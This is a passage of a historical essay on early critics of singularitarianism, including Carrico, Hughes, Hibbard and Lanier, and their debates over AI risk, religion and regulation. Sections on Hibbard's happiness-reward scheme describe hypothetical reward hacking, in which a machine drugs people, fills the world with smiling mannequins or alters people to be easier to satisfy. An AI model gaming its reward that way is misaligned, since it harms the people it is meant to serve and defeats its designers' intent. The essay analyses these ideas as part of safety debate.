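Carrico did not try to prove that superintelligence was impossible. In *Debating Singularitarians*, a post of 29 October 2007, he denied claiming "certainty" that nothing like the feared scenarios would happen. He also denied completely dismissing the 5 per cent risk that singularitarians often cited, though he thought they had made the number up. A day earlier, he had parodied appeals for money based on such numbers. He did not think that intelligence was supernatural, but said that one could regard it as an entirely worldly phenomenon and still doubt that the attempt to build it would succeed.

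Carrico accepted that software could do catastrophic damage through malware, automated weapons, information warfare and surveillance. He wanted political remedies: international treaties on automated weapons, joint policing of malware and an end to secret military budgets. He wanted them all the more because he expected that only corporations or the military could ever build anything like the machine the singularitarians imagined.

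Carrico was less cautious in another thread that month, where he wrote that two routes to advanced AI, deliberate construction and evolution from computer viruses, were both "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was a waste of time. This does not contradict his denial of certainty, since a probability close to zero is not zero. But it is a confident forecast, and he said that his critique did not depend on forecasts.

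### Nick Tarleton's reply

The September thread began with Nick Tarleton, a young singularitarian who admitted that the movement had once sounded pathological to him too. He thought people were usually right to distrust ideas that sound religious, but that "reality is under no obligation to always conform" to this rule of thumb. A technology may be possible to build even if some people treat it religiously.

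Tarleton then raised two questions he thought Carrico was avoiding. The first was whether a small group with modest resources could develop AGI, or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and gain a large advantage over everyone else. The second was how urgent the problem of superintelligence was. Tarleton considered these largely technical questions, and said that Carrico seemed to be answering "not very urgent" without looking into them. He argued that if superintelligence had a real chance of arriving within a few decades, and would transform the world if it did, society should be giving it much more thought than the almost none it was getting.

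Tarleton also explained why singularitarians said so little about politics. He agreed that when only a state or a huge corporation has the resources to build a technology, the motives of those institutions matter a great deal. He thought they matter less when a few skilled people can build it cheaply, and he expected that to be true of AGI fairly soon. His case for paying less attention to politics therefore depended on a forecast about cost, and by his reasoning, anyone who expected AGI to be expensive should have been more interested in Carrico's questions.

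Carrico answered by drawing a comparison with monks who debate how many angels fit on a pinhead. Their debate can be clever and rigorous, and it feels technical from inside the monastery, but an outsider can judge its worth without joining it. He added that a demand to discuss engineering always moved the conversation to the distant future and away from the talk's present effects.

The comparison only works if someone has already shown that there are no angels. A commenter called jfehlinger tried to make a similar case against AGI, saying that singularitarians had never persuaded the wider intellectual world that it was plausible. He cited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that human understanding depends on skills, bodies and shared practices that nobody can write down as facts and rules. If Dreyfus was right, programs built from facts and rules would fail. This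 was the kind of answer Tarleton had asked for, but it didn't rule out every route to AGI, since jfehlinger found it less implausible that someone might simulate a brain, given enough computing power.

Another exchange was about how much attention an uncertain danger deserves. A commenter called "Utilitarian" asked when public discussion of nuclear weapons would first have been useful, and which future achievements in AI would justify serious preparation. jfehlinger suggested about 1939 for nuclear weapons, but said that physicists had by then established that such a weapon was possible, which nobody had done for AI. Utilitarian replied that the human brain proves AI is possible, just as a chain reaction proves nuclear weapons are, though many more engineering steps separate the brain from AI. Utilitarian argued that those steps justify proportionally less concern, and gave the example of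 new HIV drugs. If 90 per cent of them fail in trials, a buyer should pay at most a tenth of what a certain success would be worth, but should still pay something.

jfehlinger also worried about what such beliefs do to people's morals. Someone who thinks that all of history turns on one event, and on the few people who can influence it, could justify anything. Utilitarian agreed that this was a serious problem, but said that it arises for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. If $1,000 can save a child in a poor country, then a person with the chance to embezzle $10 million and give it away already faces a terrible dilemma, and superintelligence does not come into it.

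### Utilitarian's ten points

In October, Utilitarian tried to list everything Carrico believed on these subjects and answer each item. Each entry below gives Carrico's view as Utilitarian understood it, followed by Utilitarian's reply.

1. Some of the promises, such as literal immortality or an economy without scarcity, describe things that will almost certainly never happen. Utilitarian fully agreed.
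2. Medicine may eventually stop people from ageing, but making this an open goal is counterproductive, because it provokes opposition and sounds like quackery. Utilitarian thought that only evidence could settle this. Campaigners on cancer and HIV had changed research priorities by being outspoken, and a radical demand can make a modest one look moderate.
3. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology neglect politics. Utilitarian agreed, but suspected that Carrico was partly complaining that they did not share his own politics, in which democracy is valuable for its own sake and not only for its results.
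4. Transhumanists underrate mainstream scepticism, and they forget that ordinary companies, universities and governments will develop most major technologies. Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, for instance, had been making extreme predictions for years and getting them wrong. Utilitarian thought this was correct, and added that all such estimates need very wide margins of error.
5. Libertarian dogma pervades the movement. Utilitarian found it frustrating too, but did not share it, and so saw no reason to change their mind about AI because of an attack on libertarianism.
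6. Carrico leaves more for future generations to decide, and cares more about solving immediate problems than about existential risk. Utilitarian found Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" convincing and was not troubled by a difference in values.
7. Carrico thinks superintelligence less likely within the next 25, 50 or 1,000 years. Utilitarian had already allowed for AI's poor record and for the divided opinions of computer scientists, and wanted to hear a new argument before lowering the estimate further.
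8. Singularitarians are religious cultists. Utilitarian saw some similar motives, but noted that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives too. Critics could say the same of environmentalism, socialism or the animal welfare movement, so there was no way to avoid examining the substance.
9. Worries about advanced AI are a distorted form of worries about malware. This baffled Utilitarian, who thought that people do not fear a computer virus as they would fear something with goals of its own.
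10. Talk of an intelligence explosion is a form of transcendence. Utilitarian saw nothing transcendent in the idea that a machine might go through a period of rapid self-improvement.

Utilitarian concluded that the remaining disagreements gave no strong reason to change course. The list is valuable because it separates points that Carrico tended to combine. A reader can accept the first five, as Utilitarian largely did, and still think superintelligence deserves a great deal of work. Carrico was right in much of what he said about the movement, though a lot of it had little bearing on the question Utilitarian cared about most.

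On existential risk, Carrico replied that he had no objection to democratic discussion of any danger, including extinction. He disliked that discussion of the subject had begun to resemble the talk of terror and security after the attacks of September 2001. He thought that talk had concentrated police power and enriched defence contractors. He said malware was the one subject on which singularitarian talk came close to a real problem, and that nobody had to become a singularitarian to work on it.

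Carrico refused to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible, how likely it was, or when it might come until its advocates had persuaded him that they knew what "intelligent" meant. In the post to Anissimov, he asked what being "smarter" consisted of, how many dimensions it had, and how a body might enable or limit it. He also asked why people who wanted more intelligence were so uninterested in the kind that already exists when human beings cooperate.

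Another commenter in the October thread quoted a definition from Yudkowsky, who had called intelligence "the power to know more accurately and choose between futures". Carrico would probably have found this too narrow, because he objected to treating intelligence as only a capacity to solve problems. In 2013 he complained that AI's champions overlooked the social, bodily and historical sides of intelligence.

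His demand has real force against the intelligence explosion. Chalmers's assumption of proportionate gains makes little sense unless intelligence can rise or fall by a definite amount. If it is a bundle of different abilities, a machine might improve greatly at some and hardly at all at the ones that AI research requires. The demand has much less force against the claim that such machines could be dangerous, because a machine needs only to be very good at getting results to be dangerous, whether or not anyone would call it wise. Carrico himself wanted treaties on automated weapons without first settling whether the weapons were intelligent.

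Another commenter challenged Utilitarian with Bertrand Russell's principle that a merely probable belief does not justify an action that would be disastrous if the belief were false. Burning heretics might have been right if the old theology had been completely true, but the slightest doubt made it wrong. Utilitarian did not accept that failing to save lives is so different from taking them, and pointed out that acting only on what is probably true would also exclude most political activity, since one person's chance of changing a policy is usually closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. Russell's principle is a good reason not to hurt anyone for the sake of an uncertain future, but it is a weak reason not to write research papers about one.

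When asked to put a number on how dubious the singularitarians' forecasts were, the same commenter said that a number would only give a false sense of precision, then offered "a fat zero" for the chance that a lone amateur might create an AI over the Christmas holidays. Utilitarian agreed about the amateur but thought published research had a better chance of persuading a future corporate or military project to take safety seriously. Utilitarian most wanted a proper survey of AI researchers' opinions, like those that climate scientists had carried out.

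In a comment on the October post with the scheme, Utilitarian also pointed out that some present decisions depend on guesses about the distant future. A charity may have to choose between saving five-year-olds and 50-year-olds, and if there is a good chance that today's children will live for a thousand years, the case for saving them is much stronger. Carrico replied that he had nothing against foresight, provided that people considered many possible futures and worked forward from present problems and the people who have them. This is sensible advice, but the charity could not use it to decide how much weight to give the thousand-year lives.

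### Does it matter if it looks like a religion?

Carrico, who called himself a cheerful atheist, did not object to religion that kept to its own domain. In *My Failures of Imagination*, another October post, he distinguished scientific, moral, aesthetic, ethical and political beliefs, and said that each kind has its own standards. In his view, a person may enjoy imagining a godlike machine as others enjoy a poem or a ritual, but it becomes a problem when that person presents the pleasure as science or public policy. He compared this to fundamentalists taking over a school curriculum, and admitted that the analogy was imperfect.

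Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Utilitarian's homeopathy example shows why this is a fallacy, since two patients may long equally to get well when only one of them has taken a medicine that works.

Still, the origin of a belief matters when other people rely on it as evidence. Most people cannot check arguments about AI themselves, so they give some weight to what enthusiasts think. Suppose a reader starts by giving superintelligence a 10 per cent chance within fifty years. If enthusiasts are five times as likely to believe in it when it is coming as when it is not, their belief should raise the reader's estimate to about 36 per cent. If they want so much to escape death that they would believe in superintelligence either way, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It should not fall below that, because people can also long for things that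 are going to happen.

An author's motive matters even less when readers can examine the argument directly. McDermott's objection about shrinking gains is equally strong whether or not Chalmers was hoping for heaven.

Some features that people associate with cults are warning signs in any group, religious or not, such as failed predictions for which nobody is held accountable and members who treat a leader as infallible. Outsiders can check for both, and the results for the singularitarians were mixed. Voss and Goertzel had given people reason to distrust them by the dates they predicted. Utilitarian answered that Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Minsky and the rest had no single guru above them and criticised one another a good deal, though some of them had far too many uncritical fans. The long public debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky a year later supports this answer.

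The same change of mind could also support opposite interpretations. In the comments on *A Superlative Schema*, jimf wrote that the movement's most influential figure had presented AI first as a successor to a doomed humanity, then as humanity's rescuer, and finally as the greatest danger. To jimf, this resembled a guru who turns to prophecies of doom once the following stops growing. Utilitarian, who took the figure to be Yudkowsky, had disliked the earliest view and thought he had simply corrected his mistakes. Which interpretation is right depends on whether his reasons for changing his mind were good, which the resemblance to a guru cannot show. By 2006 he had published some of those reasons, including the argument that capability does not bring benevolence.

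That argument also makes Yudkowsky an awkward fit for Carrico's scheme, in which God is both all-powerful and good. Yudkowsky mainly feared a machine with immense power and no goodness at all, so a wish for comfort explains Kurzweil's forecasts better than his. Religions have always included terror as well as comfort, though, and a story in which a few far-sighted people save the world from destruction can be flattering to those who tell it.

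Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied this apocalyptic side in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), for which he interviewed AI researchers, roboticists and users of *Second Life*. He found that the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec closely resembled Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel trapped in a divided and unsatisfactory world and look forward to a new one where they will live for ever in perfected bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, people would get there by copying their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that these ideas had influenced research funding and philosophy. His work is better evidence than a general remark that singularitarians sound religious, because he compared particular features and interviewed people. But his best cases are the optimists who hoped to live for ever, and his comparison applies less well to a researcher who doubts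 that anyone will survive.

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing lecturer at the Open University, thought that Geraci had neglected race. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), he argued that the religious side of apocalyptic AI should not be discussed apart from race, because European Christians and their descendants had used the two together to build and defend a colonial order. He connected talk of existential risk with "White Crisis", a fear among white people that they are losing their dominance. He suggested that such talk may help preserve that dominance, though perhaps only as rhetoric, and the "humanity" it describes as endangered may therefore be only a small part of humanity.

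Ali gives good reason to ask who speaks for humanity and whose disasters count as the end of the world. It is much harder to show that the purpose of the talk is to preserve white dominance. That would require evidence that the talk changes who holds power, and an explanation of why people with no interest in preserving white dominance also find the arguments convincing. Even then, the danger might be real, since a machine that used the Earth's energy and materials for other purposes would not spare anyone because of their race.

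## James Hughes and the critics inside transhumanism

James Hughes, the sociologist who ran the IEET, also thought that singularitarians resembled a religious movement. But he was a transhumanist, and he hoped for the longer lives and greater intelligence that Carrico thought people should stop dreaming about. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, whose plan for happiness-loving machines Yudkowsky had criticised, was just as hopeful. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) ends with a message to the machines, in which Hibbard wishes he could hear their music and laugh at their jokes. Hughes and Hibbard took the dangers of such machines seriously, but they disagreed with the singularitarians about politics because they wanted elected governments to deal with those dangers.

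### Millennialism and judgement about risk

Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, and that a redeemer will defeat the wicked and raise up the righteous. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and which includes Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Hughes also presented the argument in *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008), a talk at a conference on the same subject.

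Hughes started from Aaron Wildavsky, who proposed in 1987 that people's cultural outlook, such as egalitarianism or individualism, affects which technologies they fear. Later studies supported this for handguns, nuclear power and genetically modified food. Hughes thought that threats to the whole species bring out millennial hopes, which are older and deeper than these outlooks. He found such hopes in Europe, India and China over several thousand years, and in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed to rest on science or the nation. People who believe in nothing supernatural can therefore hold them too.

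Hughes warned in his abstract that people may overestimate or underestimate a catastrophic risk, or respond to it with fatalism or some other unsuitable attitude. He wanted to separate well-founded estimates of risk from these psychological biases. Unlike Carrico, who had treated the religious parallel as a reason not to discuss the singularitarians' forecasts, Hughes used it to discuss them more carefully.

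In 2012 Hughes applied the idea to particular singularitarians, who went wrong in different ways:

- **Fatalism.** Kurzweil held that his curves had continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes compared this to a prophecy that comes true whatever anyone does. If the future arrives by itself, citizens have no reason to organise, which he thought partly explained why the idea appealed to libertarians.
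- **Despair.** The computer scientist Hugo de Garis thought that runaway machines were the likelier outcome.
- **Belief in an elect.** Moravec expected robots to supersede humanity, and warned that people who stayed too long on Earth might be "eaten" for their materials. Some human minds might escape this by moving into machines. Hughes thought that most singularitarians expected to be among the lucky ones.
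- **Messianism.** Hughes placed Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute here. He described them as a semi-monastic group trying to build a god that would protect humanity from a bad machine, and called this a form of magical thinking.

Other believers welcomed the comparison with religion. The futurist John Smart expected people and machines to merge into a "global brain", and often noted how closely this resembled the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's vision of humanity uniting with God. Most singularitarians objected angrily to the comparison. Hughes quoted a defence from Wikipedia, which he assumed a singularitarian had written. It listed the differences: the singularity would have natural causes, its outcome was uncertain and depended on what people did, and it involved no revenge on unbelievers.

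That defence works better for Yudkowsky than for Kurzweil. Yudkowsky had defined a singularitarian as a person who works for the singularity, and someone who thinks the outcome depends on human action is hardly a fatalist. The charge of messianism is more serious, but relying on a few programmers is foolish only if Hanson was right that no single project would get far ahead of the rest. Hughes could point out that people are tempted to believe in a small group of saviours, but he needed a view about the technology to show that the belief was wrong.

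He was also puzzled that people who expected an apocalypse did so little about it. Few had done more than give a couple of dollars to Friendly AI research. He suggested that they saw the computer as their way to change the world and seldom lived near anyone who agreed with them. Perhaps many of them were less certain than they sounded.

### Regulation, healthcare and a basic income

Hughes's alternative was to pursue very ambitious aims through ordinary politics. The technoprogressives had first argued with libertarian transhumanists about whether governments should fund new technologies and regulate their safety, and whether fair access to enhancement required universal healthcare. As talk of catastrophe grew, they also argued about whether public policy could reduce the largest risks. Hughes thought it could, and he approved of how Bostrom's work on extinction had pushed many transhumanists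 to think about regulation and security.

Hughes already supported the guaranteed income that he later wrote into the *Technoprogressive Declaration*, because he thought only collective action would make sure automation freed people instead of impoverishing them. He criticised "bourgeois" futurists who expected technology to end scarcity without public provision, or through free markets alone.

By 2012 Hughes's list of hopes included anti-ageing medicine and cognitive enhancement for everyone, a shorter working week and a world government. He admitted that this project had "distinctly millenarian possibilities" and hoped that an egalitarian kind of millennialism might help advance it. He wanted to keep utopian hope in politics but attach it to institutions people could build and vote on. His theory gives no clear rule for telling when that hope has begun to distort their judgement.

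Hughes had suggested at the 2007 Singularity Summit that governments might have to treat dangerous AI like nuclear weapons. A commenter on Carrico's blog recalled another talk in which Hughes showed a slide from *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film about a military computer that takes control of the world. According to the commenter, Hughes said he had known since he was about ten that AI was coming. The commenter found his eagerness to regulate a little authoritarian, since nobody knew whether such a machine was possible. Carrico defended regulating software that distributes costs and risks unfairly, but thought talk of imaginary machines only inflamed the discussion.

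Hibbard had no such reservation. In April 2007, he recommended Hughes's paper on the global regulation of potentially apocalyptic technologies in his running list of writings and recommendations, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. By then he had been arguing for regulation for six years.

### Hibbard's loving machines

In his 2001 article, Hibbard thought Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines in about thirty years was too optimistic and allowed about a hundred. He also rejected controlling them with rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because he thought rules are always ambiguous and feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

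He preferred to give machines the right values. In the scheme that Yudkowsky later criticised, people would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build that ability permanently into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. The powerful machine would learn to predict how its actions affected people's future happiness and would act on those predictions.

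Hibbard saw that the choice of formula mattered, because a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. If three people score 2, 8 and 8, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 when the person who scores 2 dies. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also wanted it to have no interests of its own, because he thought people would never understand its thoughts well enough to notice when those interests conflicted with theirs.

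He worried about equality too. He wrote that the highest human IQ is only about twice the average, but the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. People who moved their minds into machines could leave everyone else at their mercy. He therefore wanted to offer superintelligence and an indefinite lifespan only to those who accepted the same built-in love for everybody.

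Hibbard expected voters to reject Bill Joy's proposal for a ban, because wealth without work would tempt them too much. But he thought they would support a law requiring machines to love people, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

### Who would choose the machine's values?

The Singularity Institute had predicted that any rules Congress made would be unworkable. It counted on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. He argued that researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and their owners would choose the values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.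 He expected the danger to come from systems that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through government, could make the owners of these systems protect everyone's interests.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger was doing so by accident. He argued that giving a machine chosen values would be extremely hard. Anyone who learned how could also find a fair way to represent the whole species, and anyone else would get a machine that did not follow their wishes. He concluded that people fighting over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

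He thought Hibbard's politics required AI that worked as a tool for its users, improved at about the same rate everywhere, and had a design that officials could inspect for safety. He instead expected one system to improve itself very rapidly. He accepted that programs owned by powerful organisations could have major social effects without being able to improve themselves in this way. Such programs might be a matter for "ordinary politics", he wrote, but they were not the kind of AI he worried about. Many of the systems that AI ethics later studied are of the kind he set aside.

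Yudkowsky's dismissal of conflicts of interest, unlike his point about accidents, depends on people's good character. He found it hard to believe that a person who truly understood how to build a moral mind would use the skill for something "small and mean". But many skilled people work for employers whose aims they would not have chosen, and Hibbard was right to ask what would happen in that case.

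Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation that would improve the odds, in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, but he produced a draft. It required any machine that could learn and performed more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. That limit was 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he used to illustrate where machine intelligence would probably first appear. The draft allowed exemptions, on application, for harmless programs above the limit.

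In the strict version of Hibbard's plan, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Powerful chips might detect when someone had joined too many of them together and stop working unless the owner had an inspection certificate. In the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and persuaded them that the design complied. Treaties would ban military use and set up international inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hibbard listed things that could defeat the plan, including a project that reached human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power he had set as the limit.

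Hibbard did not want regulation to begin immediately. Three days earlier, he had written that real machine intelligence was probably decades away and that regulating early experiments would do more harm than good. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, which would give the public time to react. He thought that without regulation, the probability of unsafe AI was close to 1. He had no good answer for countries that refused to regulate and could only hope that democracies would develop intelligent machines first.

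Yudkowsky replied that democracy "does not confer infallibility" and that Congress did not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their representatives or the Singularity Institute.

Two years later Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, argued that the Institute's advice to stay out of politics made sense only if the Institute expected to build the first true AI itself, ahead of Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it succeeded, he thought, the US government would take over the project. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee whose encryption work the government had tried to suppress in 1977.

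### Smiling faces and altered people

The technical dispute went on for almost a decade. In 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's rule by drugging everyone, or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn that human happiness involves family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he took pleasure in hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

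Yudkowsky argued in a fuller reply in 2006 that Hibbard was assuming a clever machine would notice that smiling faces were not what its designers had meant. But a machine would not reject its own code because the result seemed silly, he argued, since the code determines its goals. At first the machine cannot fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, so nobody can teach it that they don't count. Once it can, their happy signals will vastly outnumber any human frowns. Hibbard had by then revised the plan so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, subject to agreement from the people it recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, and he later opened *Magical Categories*, a post on the same problem, with Hibbard's original paragraph.

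Hibbard (2012) eventually found a different fault in his own proposal, writing in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the machine would get the most reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still thought Yudkowsky's argument about smiling faces was wrong, but said that it no longer mattered. Even a machine that never mistook a picture for a person could alter real people and then accurately measure their happiness. Hibbard had thus accepted the more general worry that a machine can do exactly what its reward encourages and still do something terrible.

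His admission also weakens the draft law, which would have required every powerful learning machine to pursue a goal that its author later rejected. Yudkowsky was right that nobody yet knew what values to write into such a law. The inspectors, licences and chip controls, however, could be useful even if experts kept changing their view of a safe design.

By 2012 the quarrel had softened. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, began by looking for points of agreement. That December the Institute gave Hibbard its prize for the best paper on AGI safety at a conference and made him a research associate. But he kept his political views. In 2016 he wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones, and he spent the following years campaigning for companies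 and governments to be open about what their systems were for.

### Carrico's objection to a democratic transhumanism

Carrico and Hughes argued for a basic income on the same panel in 2005. Both still supported it in 2009, but Carrico objected when Hughes presented it as part of transhumanism. Hughes had described transhumanism as a movement that descended from Enlightenment thinkers such as Diderot and Condorcet and had room for liberals, conservatives, anarchists and greens. He considered singularitarians only a subculture within it. Carrico thought instead that very few transhumanists cared about a basic income, while an overwhelming majority believed in some version of the singularity.

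Hughes had evidence against this. His surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, the main membership organisation, in 2003, 2005 and 2007 found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. He also reported that only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050, though Carrico's "some version" is broad enough to include people who gave no date. But by Hughes's own account, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board, pushed out the left, and came to dominate the movement with the help of Thiel's money. Carrico seems to have been wrong about what most members believed, but closer to right about who would lead them.

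Carrico also thought it was a mistake to form any political movement around technology. A green and a free-marketeer may both say they favour technology, but they want different things built, and a movement that welcomes both has to play down their disagreement. As he had with Anissimov, he accepted that Hughes was a sincere democrat but thought the movement could still weaken democracy.

He had already said that people could work on malware without becoming singularitarians, and he now asked what transhumanism added to ordinary support for medical research. He argued in the comments that the word "transhumanism" is empty if enhancement just means healthcare, and that enhancement is a fantasy if it means uploaded minds and godlike machines. He considered what remained "a scarcely concealed form of organized religiosity", even with a left-wing programme.

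This dilemma leaves out much of what Hughes wanted. A drug that slowed ageing in healthy people would go beyond what most health services now aim for but fall far short of a godlike machine, and a movement might help put it on the political agenda. But Carrico had a personal reason to distrust political labels, because he had used "technoprogressive" himself and gave it up when transhumanists began using it to improve their image. He concluded that such words encourage people to defend an identity when they should be asking who bears the burdens of a particular technology.

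### Hughes against the later critics

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. The left-wing magazine Jacobin (2025) reported Torres's argument that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans.

In 2023, Hughes and Eli Sennesh, later a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, defended left-wing futurism against the new critics in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They did so even though Hughes had complained about Thiel's influence and Moravec's indifference to ordinary people more than ten years earlier, and Torres had once written for the IEET. In a 2025 podcast interview, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*, they discussed what was wrong with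 the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what the alternative might be.

Hughes was making a serious charge when he wrote of "conspiracy theories". In 2012 he had described people on the American right who believed that a global elite was using transhumanism to turn itself into a posthuman ruling caste, and he feared that such beliefs would lead to violence. But saying that rich men pay to spread ideas they believe in is not a conspiracy theory, and Hughes himself had said it about Thiel. He had a better case against the grouping, because an acronym that begins with transhumanism makes it easy to forget the social democrats who fought the libertarians for control of that movement and lost.

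The technoprogressives have continued on a small scale. Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda Etxebarria (2024), in *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, interviewed Hughes as a "democratic transhumanist". In Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes talked to Luis Arroyo, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America and vice chairman of the New York Transhumanist Party. No single later camp inherited all the early critics' views. A reader who follows Carrico will probably find the idea of TESCREAL familiar, but one who follows Hughes has reason to resist it. Hibbard took his case for public control into the singularitarians' own institute.

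## Lanier, Jones and Nordmann on speculation presented as foresight

Hughes and Hibbard argued with the singularitarians about how to govern a future that both sides expected. Three critics outside the transhumanist movement doubted that anyone knew enough about that future to plan for it. They were Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had coined the term "virtual reality"; Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield; and Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt. All three thought that futurists were passing off guesses as foresight, for reasons that did not depend on Carrico's comparison with theology.

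Their reasons do not depend on left-wing politics either. Of the three, Jones came closest to criticising from the left. He discussed the ideologies behind nanotechnology in *Nanotechnology and visions of the future (part 2)* (2007), an article for Soundings, a journal of the British left. Carrico (2015) was pleased that Jones took the political side of his critique seriously. Lanier and Nordmann were not writing from the left. Lanier feared a widening gap between rich and poor, but he used Marxism as his example of a dogma that claims to explain everything. Nordmann criticised both enthusiasts for human enhancement and their opponents.

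### Lanier on "cybernetic totalism"

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), published on the website Edge, Lanier used the term "cybernetic totalism" for a set of linked beliefs he found among his friends and colleagues. They thought that patterns of information were the best way to understand reality, that people were only such patterns, and that subjective experience was unreal or unimportant. They also thought that something like Darwinian evolution explained all creativity, and that faster chips would make computers better as well as quicker. Their most dramatic belief was that computers would soon overtake people and gain control of matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

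Lanier did not object to computing, and said a full manifesto would also have celebrated the digital culture he enjoyed. Harvey Blume, who reviewed the manifesto for The American Prospect, thought its most distinctive feature was its objection to any theory that leaves nothing out. Blume complained that most respondents had ignored this objection and argued about practical matters.

Only the practical matters bore on superintelligence, because people can believe that experience is real and important and still expect machines to outperform humans at nearly everything. Lanier seems to have seen this, since he asked readers to judge his doubts about the predicted upheaval separately from his philosophy.

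One of those doubts concerned Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. Lanier pointed out that when a computer passed, the judge might have sunk to its level, rather than the computer having risen to the human level as Turing supposed. He thought this happened in a small way whenever people put up with stupid software. Americans, he wrote, were making themselves stupid so that credit-rating software would seem smart. They borrowed money they did not need because the software rewarded a record of borrowing.

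This is a good reason to distrust a machine's success in conversation, but not its success at a task with a fixed standard. A chess program has to win by the same rules whatever its opponent thinks of computers. But the credit example is important even if no machine ever becomes intelligent, because a crude program can shape people's lives once banks rely on it. AI ethics later took up many cases of this kind.

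### Why bad software might save humanity

Lanier's other main doubt was about software. The cost of computing power halved roughly every eighteen months, but programs seemed to grow slower and more bloated to match. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching, while his new, far faster laptop had to run overnight to do the same task.

Part of the explanation is that, for many problems, doubling the amount of data more than doubles the work. Suppose the work grows with the square of the data, and a new computer is ten times as fast but holds ten times as many files. Processing all the files then takes a hundred times as much work and ten times as long.

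Lanier also thought that software was "brittle", in that a small error could break a whole program, and that it became more so as programmers piled new code on old. He doubted that a program could escape this by rewriting itself, because in every example he knew, the parts of a system that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He argued that people had shown no sign of being able to write the software that would start an intelligence explosion, so believers were counting on computers to write it for them.

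Lanier therefore expected a different disaster. If software stayed bad, treatments that greatly extended life might be possible but very expensive, and the richest people could become almost a separate species while nearly everyone else worked on "a planet of helpdesks". He insisted that particular people would be responsible for whatever happened, and warned that treating technology as autonomous could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

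### The replies on Edge

Edge published replies from about a dozen of its regular contributors. Willard McCarty, who ran an email list for humanities scholars, reproduced parts of two of them in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (2000). George Dyson, a historian of technology, saw a possible benefit in the messy software that Lanier complained about. John von Neumann had worked out in the 1950s how to get reliable results from unreliable parts, and Dyson thought that bad code could play a similar role to those parts. Living things also depend on sloppy instructions, so he suggested that messy software might be what brought the digital world to life.

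The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had named as a totalist, asked whether the totalists were supposed to be hopelessly wrong or dangerously close to success. He thought the manifesto made most sense if they were wrong about what they would build but might build something evil instead. He also warned Lanier about Lanier's admirers. Dennett said the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who published careful criticisms of computing in 1976, had won a crowd of fans who understood almost nothing about the technology.

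The longest reply came from Ray Kurzweil the following summer. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he agreed with Lanier that subjective experience matters, but he thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", being too absorbed in today's difficulties to see the longer trend. According to Kurzweil, biochemists in the mid-1980s who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome scoffed at a plan to finish it in fifteen years. The work would have taken ten thousand years at a constant pace, but only fourteen if the pace doubled every year.

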